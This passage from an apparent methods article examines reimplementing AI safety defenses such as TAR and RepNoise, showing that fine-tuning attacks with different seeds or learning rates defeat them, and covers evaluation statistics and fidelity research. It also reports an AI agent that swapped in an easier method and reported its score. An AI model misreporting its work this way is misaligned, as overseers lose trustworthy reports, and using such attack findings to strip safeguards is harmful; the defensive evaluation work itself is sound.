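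Running the developers' own code on their released weights reproduced the reported results, even though the code had several faults. The attack computed its loss on the prompt and padding as well as the answer. About 75 percent of the test items also appeared in the data used for training and attacking the defense. The code also selected harmful examples by single labels, although the dataset repeats some questions with conflicting labels. The match therefore shows that the released files produce the published number, but not that the number measures what it should.

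Qi and colleagues also tested RepNoise with attack and test data that did not overlap. With their own attack code, the defended model ended up about as harmful as the undefended one, just as it had with the overlapping data. The overlap therefore probably does not explain why RepNoise had looked strong.

### The same attack in a different random order

The RepNoise test always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order and generated answers without randomness, so it gave the same score every time. Qi and colleagues changed only the order, shuffling the examples and running each attack with five seeds. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones. But at two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended model.

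The result for TAR was similar. Its developers wanted to keep a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology near 25 percent, the score expected from guessing, even after an attack. They had reported that, of three attacks, two failed completely and one raised accuracy to about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues reran each attack five times on the official weights with the official code. The reported figures were again within the range of the reruns, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60 percent, not far below the undefended model's 71 percent. TAR's code did enable shuffling, but a library function it called could disable the shuffling or override the seed.

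Two teams can agree and both be misled if each runs an attack only once. Suppose the attack breaks a defense under 30 percent of random orders. The defense will hold in 70 percent of runs, so the developers will probably report that it holds, and a second team will probably confirm it. Five runs will include at least one break 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). An attacker can also run the attack repeatedly and keep the most harmful model, so Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds.

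Chance can also make a faithful reimplementation look wrong. A team that trained TAR correctly and attacked it once might get 60 percent accuracy where the paper reports 25 percent, and then spend weeks looking for a nonexistent bug.

### Tests that cannot tell two versions apart

Comparing TAR's two released versions tests how much a matching score can hide. The developers made the second version after finding that the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained many biology texts, which interfered with the unlearning. Qi and colleagues evaluated both versions. The table's figures are percentages, and its last row repeats the biology test with a marker at the start of the prompt that signals a new text.

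| Test | No defense | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology, correct answers | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct answers | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval), tasks solved | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Dangerous biology with the start marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |

Judged only on the first two rows, which resemble the measures that TAR's developers used for safety and general ability, either version could be mistaken for a close copy of the other. But the first version answered nearly twice as many harmful requests as the second and still had much of the dangerous knowledge it was supposed to lose.

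The standard biology test is *saturated* here, meaning that scores have reached a limit and can hardly move further. A model with random weights would also score about 25 percent. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges that overwriting a model with noise would make it resistant to tampering, so it requires a measure of general ability. That requirement rules out the random model, but MMLU scores could not distinguish the two TAR versions.

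Two defenses can also have the same average result but differ on individual attacks. TAR's main results are averages over as many as 28 attacks in the version of the paper that Qi and colleagues cite. Only two of those attacks used a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning, which both teams found could defeat the defense. Suppose these two raised accuracy to 60 percent and the other 26 left it at 25 percent. The average would be 27.5 percent. A copy that held accuracy to 27.5 percent under every attack would have the same average but be far safer. Comparing results attack by attack would reveal the difference.

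### Mismatches that come from the test

Adding the start marker in the last row of the table raised the first version's score by almost 16 points without changing its weights. A team that downloaded the official model and used a slightly different prompt would therefore have failed to reproduce the official result. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, its accuracy exceeded 45 percent.

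The second version's biology score was stable, but the same marker had a large effect on some of its other scores:

| Test | No defense, without marker | No defense, with marker | Second version, without marker | Second version, with marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 64.7 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 54.9 | 56.1 | 24.9 | 0.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 54.5 | 21.1 | 0.0 |

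Testing the undefended model first is therefore useful but not sufficient. A team could match the published scores for ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost exactly, conclude that its test was correct, and then blame its copy of TAR for a collapse that the prompt had caused.

The software used to run an attack also affects its results. Qi and colleagues replaced each developer team's custom training code with a widely used library, keeping the nominal settings. The attacks on both defenses became more consistent and usually more successful. Small changes to the fine-tuning settings also made some attacks on TAR much more reliable. All of these tests used the official weights, so errors in copying the defense cannot explain the differences, whereas a team that had trained its own copy could not have ruled them out this way.

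Qi and colleagues contacted the developers of TAR and RepNoise to confirm that the reimplementations were correct, and reported TAR's second version by default because TAR's developers asked them to. That version fixed the sensitivity to chat format, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with gibberish. RepNoise's developers had already acknowledged that high learning rates could break their defense.

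TAR's published claim has also changed. Qi and colleagues quote it as resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but a February 2025 version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claims resistance to hundreds of steps and tests up to 26 attacks. That paper also reports that RepNoise was not robust in its tests, which supports the finding about RepNoise, though TAR's developers were comparing it with their own method.

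### An unexplained mismatch for SimNPO

Sometimes a team cannot find the cause of a mismatch. While building *K-Bench*, Yu and colleagues ran the documented OpenUnlearning recipe for SimNPO, a variant of NPO, on the TOFU questions about invented authors. The model remained useful, but its forgetting did not match the published result. They measured forgetting partly with the *truth ratio*, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to wrong and right answers. The two published values for the forget set were 0.00001 and 0.0003, but Yu and colleagues got 0.52 and 0.57.

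These values differ by a factor of more than a thousand, which seems far too much for an unlucky seed to explain. The port's loss had passed Yu and colleagues' differential test, so the training objective was probably correct. But the toolkit's release does not record the configuration behind the published values, so a different learning rate, number of training steps or calculation of the ratio could explain the gap. Yu and colleagues assigned no fault, which seems right, because the evidence fits either a bad rerun or a bad published number.

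Their results for RMU, another unlearning method, were almost the reverse. The rerun reproduced both of the published results they checked, but the differential test could not assess RMU's loss. A reader who trusted only outcomes would accept the RMU port and reject the SimNPO port, even though, of the two, only SimNPO passed the loss comparison.

Matching RMU's published result also did not predict how RMU would behave in the main *K-Bench* ranking, where it led on one base model and collapsed on another. SimNPO made the agent collapse on all three base models. Those collapses are weak evidence against the original SimNPO, because the team never reproduced its published forgetting.

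### How much faithful implementations differ

A copy can also miss the published score even when no one has made a mistake, because a description leaves some choices open and programmers make them differently. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured this variation on small machine-learning problems. They used a language model to write specifications that stated what a method had to do and which choices were left open. AI agents then wrote separate programs for each specification. The study covered 3,048 such assignments on 31 tabular classification tasks, and a language model judged whether each program followed its specification.

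One specification required adding the products of pairs of input features but did not set the learning rate or the scaling of the data. Three programs written from it classified 221, 217 and 212 of 231 test items correctly, compared with 216 for the ordinary method. A researcher who saw only one of these programs would think the added products helped if it scored 221 but hurt if it scored 212. With so few test items, chance may explain part of the spread.

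In the largest batch, the standard deviation among programs judged faithful was 1.17 accuracy points for agents with tightly limited steps and 0.98 for agents that worked more freely. These estimates are rough, with 95 percent intervals of 0.46 to 1.70 and 0.58 to 1.40, respectively. Small test sets accounted for a fifth to a third of the variance.

Changing the seed of a single program had less effect, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 points, and 78 percent of the programs had exactly the same accuracy with all three seeds. A team that reran its own program three times would often see no variation and could easily conclude that any other score came from a mistake.

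Some of the variation among "faithful" programs probably comes from mistakes. On a gesture-recognition task, eight programs for one specification all passed the fidelity check, yet their accuracy had a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Two scored 55.9 percent and another scored 17.1 percent. The low-scoring program stopped its solver after 300 iterations, before reaching a solution, though its other settings differed too. This looks like a failure of dosage that the judges missed. They had caught every empty or mismatched program that Ning and colleagues planted as a control, but those were much more obvious.

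### Why more seeds are not enough

Ning and colleagues use a standard formula to separate the two sources of variation. If a team writes *J* independent implementations of a method and runs each with *K* seeds, the variance of its average score is

σM²/J + σR²/(JK),

where σM is the standard deviation between implementations and σR is the standard deviation between seeds. The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the team's average and the average over all the implementations it could have written.

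Suppose σM is 1.2 points and σR is 0.6. Three runs could be three seeds of one program or one seed each of three programs:

| Design | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One program, one seed | 1.44 + 0.36 = 1.80 | 1.34 |
| One program, three seeds | 1.44 + 0.12 = 1.56 | 1.25 |
| Three programs, one seed each | 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60 | 0.77 |

Two extra programs reduce both terms, but two extra seeds barely help because they leave the first term unchanged. Even with unlimited seeds, the standard error for one program could not fall below 1.2.

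However, writing a new implementation usually takes longer than running a new seed. By the formula, if total time is fixed, a second seed per implementation is worthwhile once writing an implementation takes more than 2σM²/σR² times as long as running a seed. In this example the threshold is 8. In the study the thresholds were about 13 and 9.5, while writing and checking an implementation took only 2.6 to 3.7 times as long as running a seed, so one seed per implementation was the better choice. Rebuilding a complex defense by hand may take weeks, which would justify running more seeds, but a single implementation would still provide no information about the variation between implementations.

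The formula also assumes that the implementations are independent. Three studies that use the same toolkit's version of NPO test only one implementation, and three programs written by the same AI model may contain the same misreading of the paper.

These numbers should not be applied to safety tests, because Ning and colleagues studied only one family of AI models and four kinds of method, and measured ordinary classification accuracy with no attacker. An attack success rate may vary much more than accuracy, and randomness in the attack adds a source of variation that the formula omits. In the TAR tests, changing only the attack's seed could change the result from a complete failure to a nearly complete success. A safety team would have to estimate its own values of σM and σR before using the formula.

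### Why a faithful copy tends to score lower

Variation between implementations also biases published results. Developers who try several versions of an idea usually publish the one that did best, and part of its advantage is luck. To measure this, Ning and colleagues chose the idea whose five programs had the best average score in development tests and kept the highest-scoring program. They then compared that program with fresh implementations of the same idea on new data.

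The selected programs beat the ordinary method by 0.48 points for the limited agents and 0.80 for the freer ones. Fresh implementations beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks produced most of this gap, and the typical task showed almost none. Among the freer agents' programs that were judged faithful, removing one task reduced the gap from 0.33 points to 0.01.

Something similar could happen with defenses. TAR's developers write that they added some attacks to their tests after those attacks had broken earlier versions of the method. This is a sensible way to improve a defense, but it gave the final version an advantage on those attacks that a fresh copy may lack. A slightly lower score for the copy is therefore less suspicious than a slightly higher one, though neither shows whether the copy is faithful.

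### Setting a margin for agreement

Since even faithful copies differ, a team has to decide how large a difference to accept. A common mistake is to report that the copy's score agrees with the published one because a test found no significant difference between them. The test may only have been too small to detect one.

An early batch of comparisons in *The Implementation Lottery* is an extreme case because no result could have been significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Ning and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the best idea on 12 tasks and found no significant differences. In each comparison, the two ways gave different results on at most four tasks. With *m* differing tasks, the smallest p-value their test can produce is 2^(1−m), which is 0.125 for four. They point out how few tasks the results rest on.

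*Equivalence testing* puts the burden of proof on the claim that the results match. The team first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter for its claim. It then assumes that the true difference is at least that large and tests whether the data rule this out. To do this, the team can calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and check that the whole interval lies within the margin. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one for each end of the margin.

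The table applies a 5-point margin to three invented comparisons. In each comparison, the original and the copy receive separate random samples of harmful requests.

| Requests per system | Attack success, original and copy | Difference, with 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% and 20% | 0 (−9 to 9) | No | Not shown |
| 100 | 20% and 28% | 8 (−2 to 18) | No | Not shown |
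| 5,000 | 20% and 22% | 2 (0.7 to 3.3) | Yes | Yes |

An exact match on 100 requests is not enough to show agreement. A difference on 5,000 requests can be statistically significant but small enough to ignore. At these rates, even if the two scores are identical, a team needs about 350 requests per system for the confidence interval for the difference to fit within the margin. If the true rates are equal, the team needs about 1,100 requests per system to have an 80 percent chance of showing agreement. Using the same requests for both systems can reduce these numbers, but only if the original's results for each request are available.

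*K-Bench* does use an explicit margin. Yu and colleagues count a published unlearning result as reproduced if the usefulness score and the truth ratio are each within 0.05 of the published values. They also require two statistical tests to reach the same decision as before at the 0.05 level. The margin makes their verdicts on RMU and SimNPO easy to check. However, it applies to the scores, not their confidence intervals, so a noisy run could pass by luck. Requiring the same decision can also mislead, because p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 lead to opposite decisions from nearly identical evidence.

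The right margin depends on the claim. If the claim is that a new defense beats the original, the margin only has to be smaller than the new defense's lead over the copy, and it only has to rule out a copy that is too weak. If the claim is about the exact size of the improvement, the margin also has to rule out a copy that is too strong. The team should write down the margin before it sees the copy's score, because afterward it can nearly always find one that the score satisfies.

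The intervals in the table account only for the choice of test requests. If the claim is about the method a paper describes, the original program is one of many possible implementations, and the interval has to include that variation. With the earlier values of 1.2 and 0.6 points, the difference between one run of the original and one run of a copy has a standard error of √(1.80 + 1.80), or about 1.9 points, even with unlimited test requests. The 90 percent interval extends 3.1 points in each direction. Averaging over unlimited copies would reduce this only to 2.2 points, because the original would still have a single run. To show agreement within 2 points, a team would need more implementations or runs from the original developers, no matter how many copies it made.

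## Whether measured fidelity predicts results

Checking fidelity is worthwhile only if a more faithful copy gives results closer to the original's. Behavioral scientists have tested a related assumption, that programs work better when staff deliver them more faithfully. Both assumptions imply that a more faithful copy should work better when the original works, but if the original doesn't work, the first implies that a perfectly faithful copy should fail too.

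### Evidence from prevention programs

The strongest evidence that fidelity predicts results comes from programs for children and adolescents, such as mentoring, drug prevention and anti-bullying campaigns. *Implementation Matters* (Durlak and DuPre, 2008) identified 59 studies that measured how well staff delivered a program and compared it with outcomes. In 45 of them (76 percent), better delivery was associated with significantly better results on at least half of the outcomes. In eight of the other 14, delivery may have varied too little for researchers to detect a relation.

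Durlak and DuPre also drew on five meta-analyses covering another 483 studies. In one, mentoring programs that monitored their own delivery had an average effect size of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for programs that reported no monitoring. But monitoring is not a measure of fidelity, and an organization that monitors its staff may be better run in other ways.

Another meta-analysis covered 46 drug prevention programs with an average effect of only 0.02. Its researchers used regression to estimate that the average would have been 0.24 if staff had delivered every program consistently and intensively and the comparison groups had received no other services. Nobody observed this result, and part of the increase comes from the assumption about the comparison groups, which widens the difference in services between groups without improving delivery.

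How researchers measure delivery also matters. In one drug prevention study, the staff's own reports of dosage were related to none of the three outcomes, while observers' ratings were related to all three.

Programs often had positive results with only about 60 percent implementation. Few studies reached more than 80 percent, and none recorded 100 percent for every provider. Most of this evidence is correlational, so some of the benefit may come from capable staff, who would get better results with any program.

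### Functional Family Therapy in Washington State

Functional Family Therapy treats teenagers in trouble with the law, together with their families, in about 12 sessions. *Washington State's Implementation of Functional Family Therapy for Juvenile Offenders*, from the Washington State Institute for Public Policy, notes that the earlier evidence came from therapists who worked for the program's company or under its direct supervision. The state then funded local courts to run the program, much as outside teams reimplement a defense that only its developers have tested.

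The institute compared participants in 14 courts with a randomly assigned comparison group. According to Youth Today's *The Pitch for High Fidelity* (2006), the two groups had almost the same rate of new felony convictions. But the results differed by how well the therapists had followed the program. WSIPP's *Outcome Evaluation of Washington State's Research-Based Programs for Juvenile Offenders* (2004) reports that competent delivery reduced felony reoffending by 38 percent. Each dollar spent on competent therapists saved an estimated $10.69 in crime costs, compared with $2.77 for all therapists.

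An evaluator who saw only the overall conviction rates could have made a Type III error. But random assignment to the program does not make the clients of good and poor therapists comparable. The researchers also examined competence after seeing a disappointing overall result, and by then a chance pattern can easily look like an explanation. Mann and colleagues avoided this problem in the 3D trial by analyzing delivery before they knew the outcome.

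Later evaluations in the same state did not confirm the finding. *Functional Family Therapy in a Probation Setting* (Peterson, 2017) studied youths who started treatment between 2010 and 2012 and found no evidence that the program reduced reoffending. *Washington State's Functional Family Therapy Program* (WSIPP, 2023) covered 2003 to 2017 and found that 53.3 percent of youths who started the therapy reoffended within 18 months, compared with 43.2 percent of similar youths who did not start it.

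Therapist competence made little difference this time. Compared with youths outside the program, reoffending was 9.4 percentage points higher with less competent therapists, 11.4 points higher with competent ones and 11.2 points higher with highly competent ones.

These figures don't overturn the 2004 result, because the two studies made different comparisons. The 2004 comparison group was on a waiting list, while most youths in the later comparison group probably received some other help. Families in the later study also chose whether to take part, and courts may have sent the hardest cases to the best therapists. The evaluations suggest that how a program is delivered can determine whether it appears to work, but that a competence score from one period may not predict results in another.

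### Evidence from psychotherapy

Research on psychotherapy gives much less support to the assumption. *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome* (Webb, DeRubeis and Barber, 2010) combined results from 36 studies. The correlation with patients' outcomes was 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, and neither differed significantly from zero. Competence therefore accounted for about half a percent of the variation in outcomes (0.07 squared). Results varied considerably between studies, so these averages may hide real effects in some settings.

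In *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, Power, Noble and colleagues (2022) updated this work with 62 studies. They separately analyzed the studies that accounted for patients sharing a therapist, since some therapists get better results whatever method they use. In the table, *integrity* means a combined score, usually for adherence and competence, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant correlation.

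| Measure of delivery | Webb and colleagues | Power and colleagues, ordinary designs | Power and colleagues, designs that account for therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Competence | 0.07 | 0.17* | 0.03 |
| Integrity | Not reported | 0.15* | 0.23* |

The drop in the competence correlation from 0.17 to 0.03 might mean that competence scores partly measure a therapist's general ability. But the lower figure comes from only seven samples, and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so the true correlation could still be 0.17. The integrity results come from only four and three samples, and researchers defined integrity in different ways.

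Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019), in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*, similarly found a significant relation between adherence and outcome in studies of young patients, but adherence accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in outcome. The meta-analysis *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* examined comparisons between humanistic therapies and others, which resemble rankings of defenses, and found no sign that adherence affected how the therapies compared.

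### Why the correlations may be so small

The simplest explanation is that following the manual closely contributes little to recovery, at least in the therapies studied. But adherence could strongly affect recovery and still have a near-zero correlation with it, for at least three reasons.

Many of the studies were clinical trials, which train and supervise therapists so that they deliver the treatment in much the same way. Suppose adherence scores among therapists in general have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.40 with outcomes. If a trial's training reduces the standard deviation to 5 points, the correlation falls to about 0.11, even though each point of adherence helps patients as much as before.

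Poor measurement reduces the correlation further. If half the variance in the trial's adherence scores were error, the correlation would fall from 0.11 to about 0.08. Power and colleagues point out that some early studies counted particular actions by the therapist or used generic checklists instead of validated measures. On average, raters scored only about a third of the sessions.

Therapists also adapt to their patients, which can hide the benefit of adherence. Suppose following the manual closely adds 5 points to any patient's improvement, but therapists do so only with severely ill patients, who would otherwise improve by 15 points. Mildly ill patients improve by 20 points without it. Both groups improve by 20 points, so adherence appears useless even though it helped every patient who received it. *Treatment adherence*, a study of therapist flexibility, found better outcomes when therapists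 varied how closely they followed the approach within a single client's treatment. A fixed amount of adherence may therefore be the wrong thing to measure.

### Whether poor copying explains failed replications

When a replication fails, supporters of the original finding often reply that the new team strayed from the method. A project that repeated 100 published psychology experiments gave psychologists a good opportunity to test this reply. In 11 cases, the original authors had raised concerns about the new protocol beforehand, and the final design did not address them. Only one of these 11 replications succeeded, and critics blamed the unresolved problems.

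*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) revised the protocols of ten of the 11 studies through formal peer review before collecting new data. Several laboratories then ran both the earlier protocol and the revised one, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study. Both protocols should have succeeded if small samples had caused the earlier failures, but only the revised one should have if the cause was poor design.

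Neither set of protocols did much better. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.04 with the earlier protocols and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Combining each original study with all three attempts to replicate it gave a median of 0.07, and the largest of the ten combined effects was 0.15.

This is strong evidence against blaming these failures on mistakes that experts could identify, especially since Ebersole and colleagues chose studies in which such mistakes were a likely explanation. It also suggests that an objection from the original authors shouldn't be enough to dismiss a failed replication.

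Fidelity may still matter despite this result. If the original effects were close to zero, no improvement to the protocol could have revealed them, and these studies would provide little evidence about how much fidelity matters when an effect is real. Reviewers can also correct only the departures they notice. A reviewer of a PPO reimplementation in 2017 might have approved it without asking about reward rescaling, which the PPO paper barely described. The ten studies were selected for their disputed designs, so they cannot represent replications in general.

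In machine learning, the objection that a copy was poor has sometimes been correct. For example, retuning moved the LSTM from last place to first on Penn Treebank. If a defense's developers name a specific departure from the original, a team can correct it and run both versions against the same attacks, much as Ebersole and colleagues compared the two protocols.

### Strict fidelity and local adaptation

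Evaluators also disagree about whether staff should try to match the original at all. Supporters of strict fidelity worry that local changes will remove whatever makes a program work. Supporters of adaptation argue that a program designed for one community may be confusing or irrelevant in another, and that people are more likely to attend a program that fits their needs.

All three studies of adaptation in Durlak and DuPre's review found that it improved outcomes. Berkel, Mauricio and colleagues argue in *Putting the Pieces Together* (2011) that the apparent conflict between adaptation and fidelity depends partly on how researchers count changes. If every change counts as lost fidelity, a teacher who adds a useful exercise gets the same score as one who skips a required exercise.

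One of the three studies, by Blakely and colleagues, separated additions to a program from modifications of it. One addition came from a program leader who lined the children up at the end of a session and asked each a question about what they had learned. An example of a modification was a community that asked victims of youth crime for written statements, when the original program required them to attend hearings. Additions improved outcomes beyond the effect of fidelity, while modifications had no significant effect.

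Additions were also more common where fidelity was high, so they may partly reflect capable staff. The evidence on modifications is mixed, too. In a heart-health program for schoolchildren, students learned more about diet when teachers modified more of the activities, and some of the gains disappeared when teachers made fewer changes.

Carroll and colleagues take the middle position that staff can adapt a program as long as its essential components stay fixed. This requires knowing which components are essential, but Berkel and colleagues report that researchers have rarely tested which ones are.

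The middle position suits defenses because copying every detail can make a copy less faithful. Ebersole and colleagues give the example of an experiment that depends on participants recognizing familiar objects. Objects familiar in Europe may be unfamiliar in Asia, so a better replication would use objects that are equally familiar to the new participants. The FALCON port in *K-Bench* made a similar change when it looked up weights by name instead of by their position in a list.

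The studies of adaptation measured whether participants benefited, so they cannot justify additions when the aim is to test someone else's method. A school that wants less drug use should welcome an extra exercise that helps, whoever thought of it. But if a team adds training data to a published defense and the model becomes safer, the result may not be evidence about the original defense.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

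Behavioral programs and AI defenses differ in four ways that affect how much of this evidence applies to the defenses. The most obvious is that researchers can copy code exactly and inspect every line, while no program in Durlak and DuPre's review was fully implemented by every provider. The framework's treatment of adherence as a percentage is also less suited to code. A thirteen-session parenting course that drops five sessions still teaches the other eight, but if one term in a loss function has the wrong sign, training can push the model in the wrong direction even though 99 percent of the code is correct. The finding that about 60 percent implementation is often enough therefore has no clear equivalent for code.

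Exact copying also allows better tests of whether fidelity matters, because researchers can change one setting and train again instead of relying on correlations between therapists. When Pang and colleagues changed the weight decay, accuracy under the PGD attack changed by 7 points. The weak correlations in psychotherapy are therefore a poor reason to doubt that small departures can matter for a defense.

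A defense also has no human deliverer who might get tired or decide to skip a difficult step, and a training script skips such a step only if someone programmed it to. Quality of delivery therefore depends less on each session and mainly on the people who tune the defense beforehand.

Researchers who reimplement a defense can still react to their results, which could mislead anyone who compares published studies. A team whose copy performs badly may audit it thoroughly and write to the original authors, while a team whose copy scores well may stop checking. Careful checking would then be associated with worse scores even if it improves every copy. Similarly, close adherence in psychotherapy can be associated with severe illness.

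Participant responsiveness loses most of its original meaning because a model does not consent to training or lose interest in it. In the 2023 WSIPP evaluation, youths who completed the therapy reoffended at a rate 8.0 points above the comparison group's, and those who dropped out reoffended at a rate 15.8 points above it. Families who stayed may have differed from those who left, so the gap doesn't show how much completing the therapy helped. A model cannot drop out, so motivation does not complicate a comparison between full and partial training, but researchers still need to check receipt.

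The lack of consent also removes one of the main arguments for adaptation. Berkel and colleagues suggest that local changes can give staff a sense of ownership and encourage participants to attend, but neither benefit applies to a model's weights. Technical fit with the new base model is still a good reason to change a defense.

The most serious difference is that an attacker looks for the worst case. Prevention studies usually measure average benefits, so a fault that affects one participant in twenty has little effect on the result. Suppose that each of 20 types of attack succeeds 10 percent of the time against an original guard. A copy matches it on 19 types but has a fault that lets the remaining type succeed 90 percent of the time. Averaged across all 20 types, attacks on the copy succeed 14 percent of the time, but an attacker who discovers the fault can succeed 90 percent of the time.

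A determined attacker weakens the framework's link between fidelity and outcomes, because a small departure from the original defense can destroy most of the protection. Component analysis based on average results also becomes less reliable, since it could classify the part that stops the twentieth attack as unimportant. Coverage matters more, because attackers can concentrate on whatever the defense does not reach.

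A worst-case test can also fail to detect a poor copy. If one type of attack already succeeds 90 percent of the time against the original, a copy can be much weaker against several other types without raising the worst-case success rate. This and wide margins of error may help explain why 35 of the 36 ensemble contrasts in *Blind, Not Weak* did not change detectably after Zhang and colleagues corrected their code.

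## Reaching a verdict on a reimplementation

A team that has checked its copy's components, dose, tuning and comparison group still has to decide what its results show about the original. Fidelity research offers little help with this step. *Fidelity is not easy!* (Ginsburg, Hoben and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in Canadian nursing homes that encouraged managers to include care aides in discussions of residents' care. The researchers measured fidelity in detail but found little guidance on how to treat departures from the plan or combine the measurements into an overall assessment.

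The procedure below is therefore a proposal, not an established standard. It borrows most from *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, in which Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) designed a way to check mathematical and statistical results produced by AI. They worry that software can correctly verify something other than what the researcher claimed. A comparison of defenses has the same weakness, since a test can correctly measure a program that differs from the defense named in the table.

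### Five steps

1. Name the original and the claim. State which form of the original the claim is about, on which base model, and what result would support the claim.
2. List the essential components, with the evidence that each one is essential.
3. Record every deviation under adherence, dosage, receipt, quality of delivery and differentiation, and note anything that nobody could check.
4. Estimate whether each deviation makes the copy weaker or stronger, and by how much at most.
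5. Choose a verdict by asking whether the claim would survive the largest plausible error.

The team should write down the claim before running anything, because they may be tempted to switch to an easier one later. Salunkhe and colleagues describe an AI agent that was supposed to reproduce one method's result. Before writing any code, it switched to a method from the same paper that was easier to implement, and it then reported that method's score.

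An ambiguous claim needs a separate verdict for each meaning. Eigner and colleagues tested their system on the statement that the maximum of *xe*^(−*x*) for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The maximum is 1/*e*, or about 0.368, so the statement is true if 0.37 is rounded and false if it is exact. The system checked both readings and left the choice to a person. "TAR fails" is similarly ambiguous, because it could refer to the released weights or to the method in the paper.

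In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reached separate verdicts on three claims about LeWorldModel, which learns to predict how a simulated environment will change and uses the predictions to plan a route to a goal. Singh's reimplementation reproduced the finding that the model's internal activity reveals where the agent is. It reproduced the claimed planning success under only one of two published test procedures. The released configuration did not produce such a model until Singh corrected four settings. Singh did not run the original training script, and so does not claim that the original training fails.

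A team can draw up the list of essential components from ablations, the released code and the original authors' advice. *Developing an implementation fidelity checklist for a vocational rehabilitation intervention* describes an expert panel that discussed which components were "core" and which were only "desirable". The panel also wanted assessors to quote evidence for each component from the treatment records and note where it came from. For a defense, a team could similarly cite the line of code that implements each component.

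The record of deviations should come from source code where possible. Singh compared 40 elements of the copy with the original's code, and none of the four most damaging deviations appeared in any released configuration file. One of them gave the model only one of every five actions the agent had taken, so the model's input could not account for how far the agent had moved.

Eigner and colleagues grade each deviation as critical, major or minor. In a defense study, researchers can often also estimate the size of a deviation's effect. The best estimate comes from correcting the deviation and rerunning the test, as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed the leaked information from their baselines. Published results on how sensitive a defense is to a setting are a weaker guide, because the sensitivity may differ on another model.

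Eigner and colleagues describe a useful check, which is to change one item on purpose and see whether the result changes. If a team switches off an essential component and the attack success rate stays the same, the component may never have worked in the copy, or it may overlap with another component. The team should look at the component's immediate effect before deciding which explanation is right.

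### Four verdicts and how to report them

The table gives the four verdicts for a hypothetical defense called Bastion, which trains a model on simulated attacks. Its developers released weights for Model A, and another team rebuilt the defense for Model B.

| Verdict | When it applies | How to word the claim | Name in the results table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a claim about the original | The copy has every essential component, and the claim survives the largest plausible error | "The new defense beats Bastion on Model B" | Bastion (reimplemented; checked against released weights) |
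| Supports a claim about the family of methods | The copy departs from Bastion but keeps the feature that defines a wider group, and the claim is about that feature | "Training on simulated attacks can protect Model B" | Simulated-attack training (based on Bastion) |
| Supports a claim about this copy only | The test is sound, but the copy lacks an essential component or the possible error could overturn the claim | "The new defense beats our reimplementation of Bastion" | Bastion-R (our code; half the training data) |
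| Undecided | The test may be faulty, or nobody can establish what the team ran | "These runs support no conclusion about Bastion" | Bastion-R (unverified), outside the ranking |

The copy-only verdict usually applies when a copy misses its published score for unknown reasons but the study has good controls. In *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, Rabby and Auer (2026) reimplemented a method that learns from networks of connected items by predicting their hidden parts. On one of the original benchmarks, their copy scored 0.686 against a published 0.874, so they limit every claim to their own version. Their diagnosis of what went wrong in that version still stands, because its comparisons used the same data and scoring code throughout.

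A verdict on a whole family of methods needs more caution, because a single reimplementation can show that a kind of method works but not that every method of that kind fails. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested methods for finding the step where an AI agent went wrong. They rebuilt one published system with reconstructed prompts, and their version scored well below the original's published accuracy. They label it "Reimplementation" in their table and say it represents the system's architecture, not the system itself.

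That label is accurate, but the family claim may still be too broad. The rebuilt system did not clearly beat a rule that uses only the position of each step in the agent's work and ignores the content. Better prompts might have changed that, so this failure is weak evidence about the architecture, and the copy-only verdict would have been safer.

The same study has a good example of the undecided verdict. Naagarajan and Streif ran another published method from its released code and, in two cases, could not reproduce its reported accuracy. They starred those rows and stated that the results support no conclusion about the method. Because they ran the original code, the mismatch could have come from their test.

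Sometimes it is better to report no number. Zhang and colleagues left out the detector ReCon partly because it had no public code, and partly because they would have had to choose the data for setting its detection threshold while promoting a rival defense of their own. They argued that a poor score would have been evidence about their reconstruction, not about ReCon.

The name in the table matters because later authors often copy a score without reading the methods section, as happened with the weak baselines in metric learning. A footnote is easy to lose, so the qualification should be part of the name. The name should also describe only what the team ran, even if its code could do more. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, took their "cipher" attack from a family of several ciphers but used only Base64, a standard way of encoding data as text. They added "Base64" to the name in their list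 of attacks because "cipher" alone was ambiguous.

### Why one average score misleads

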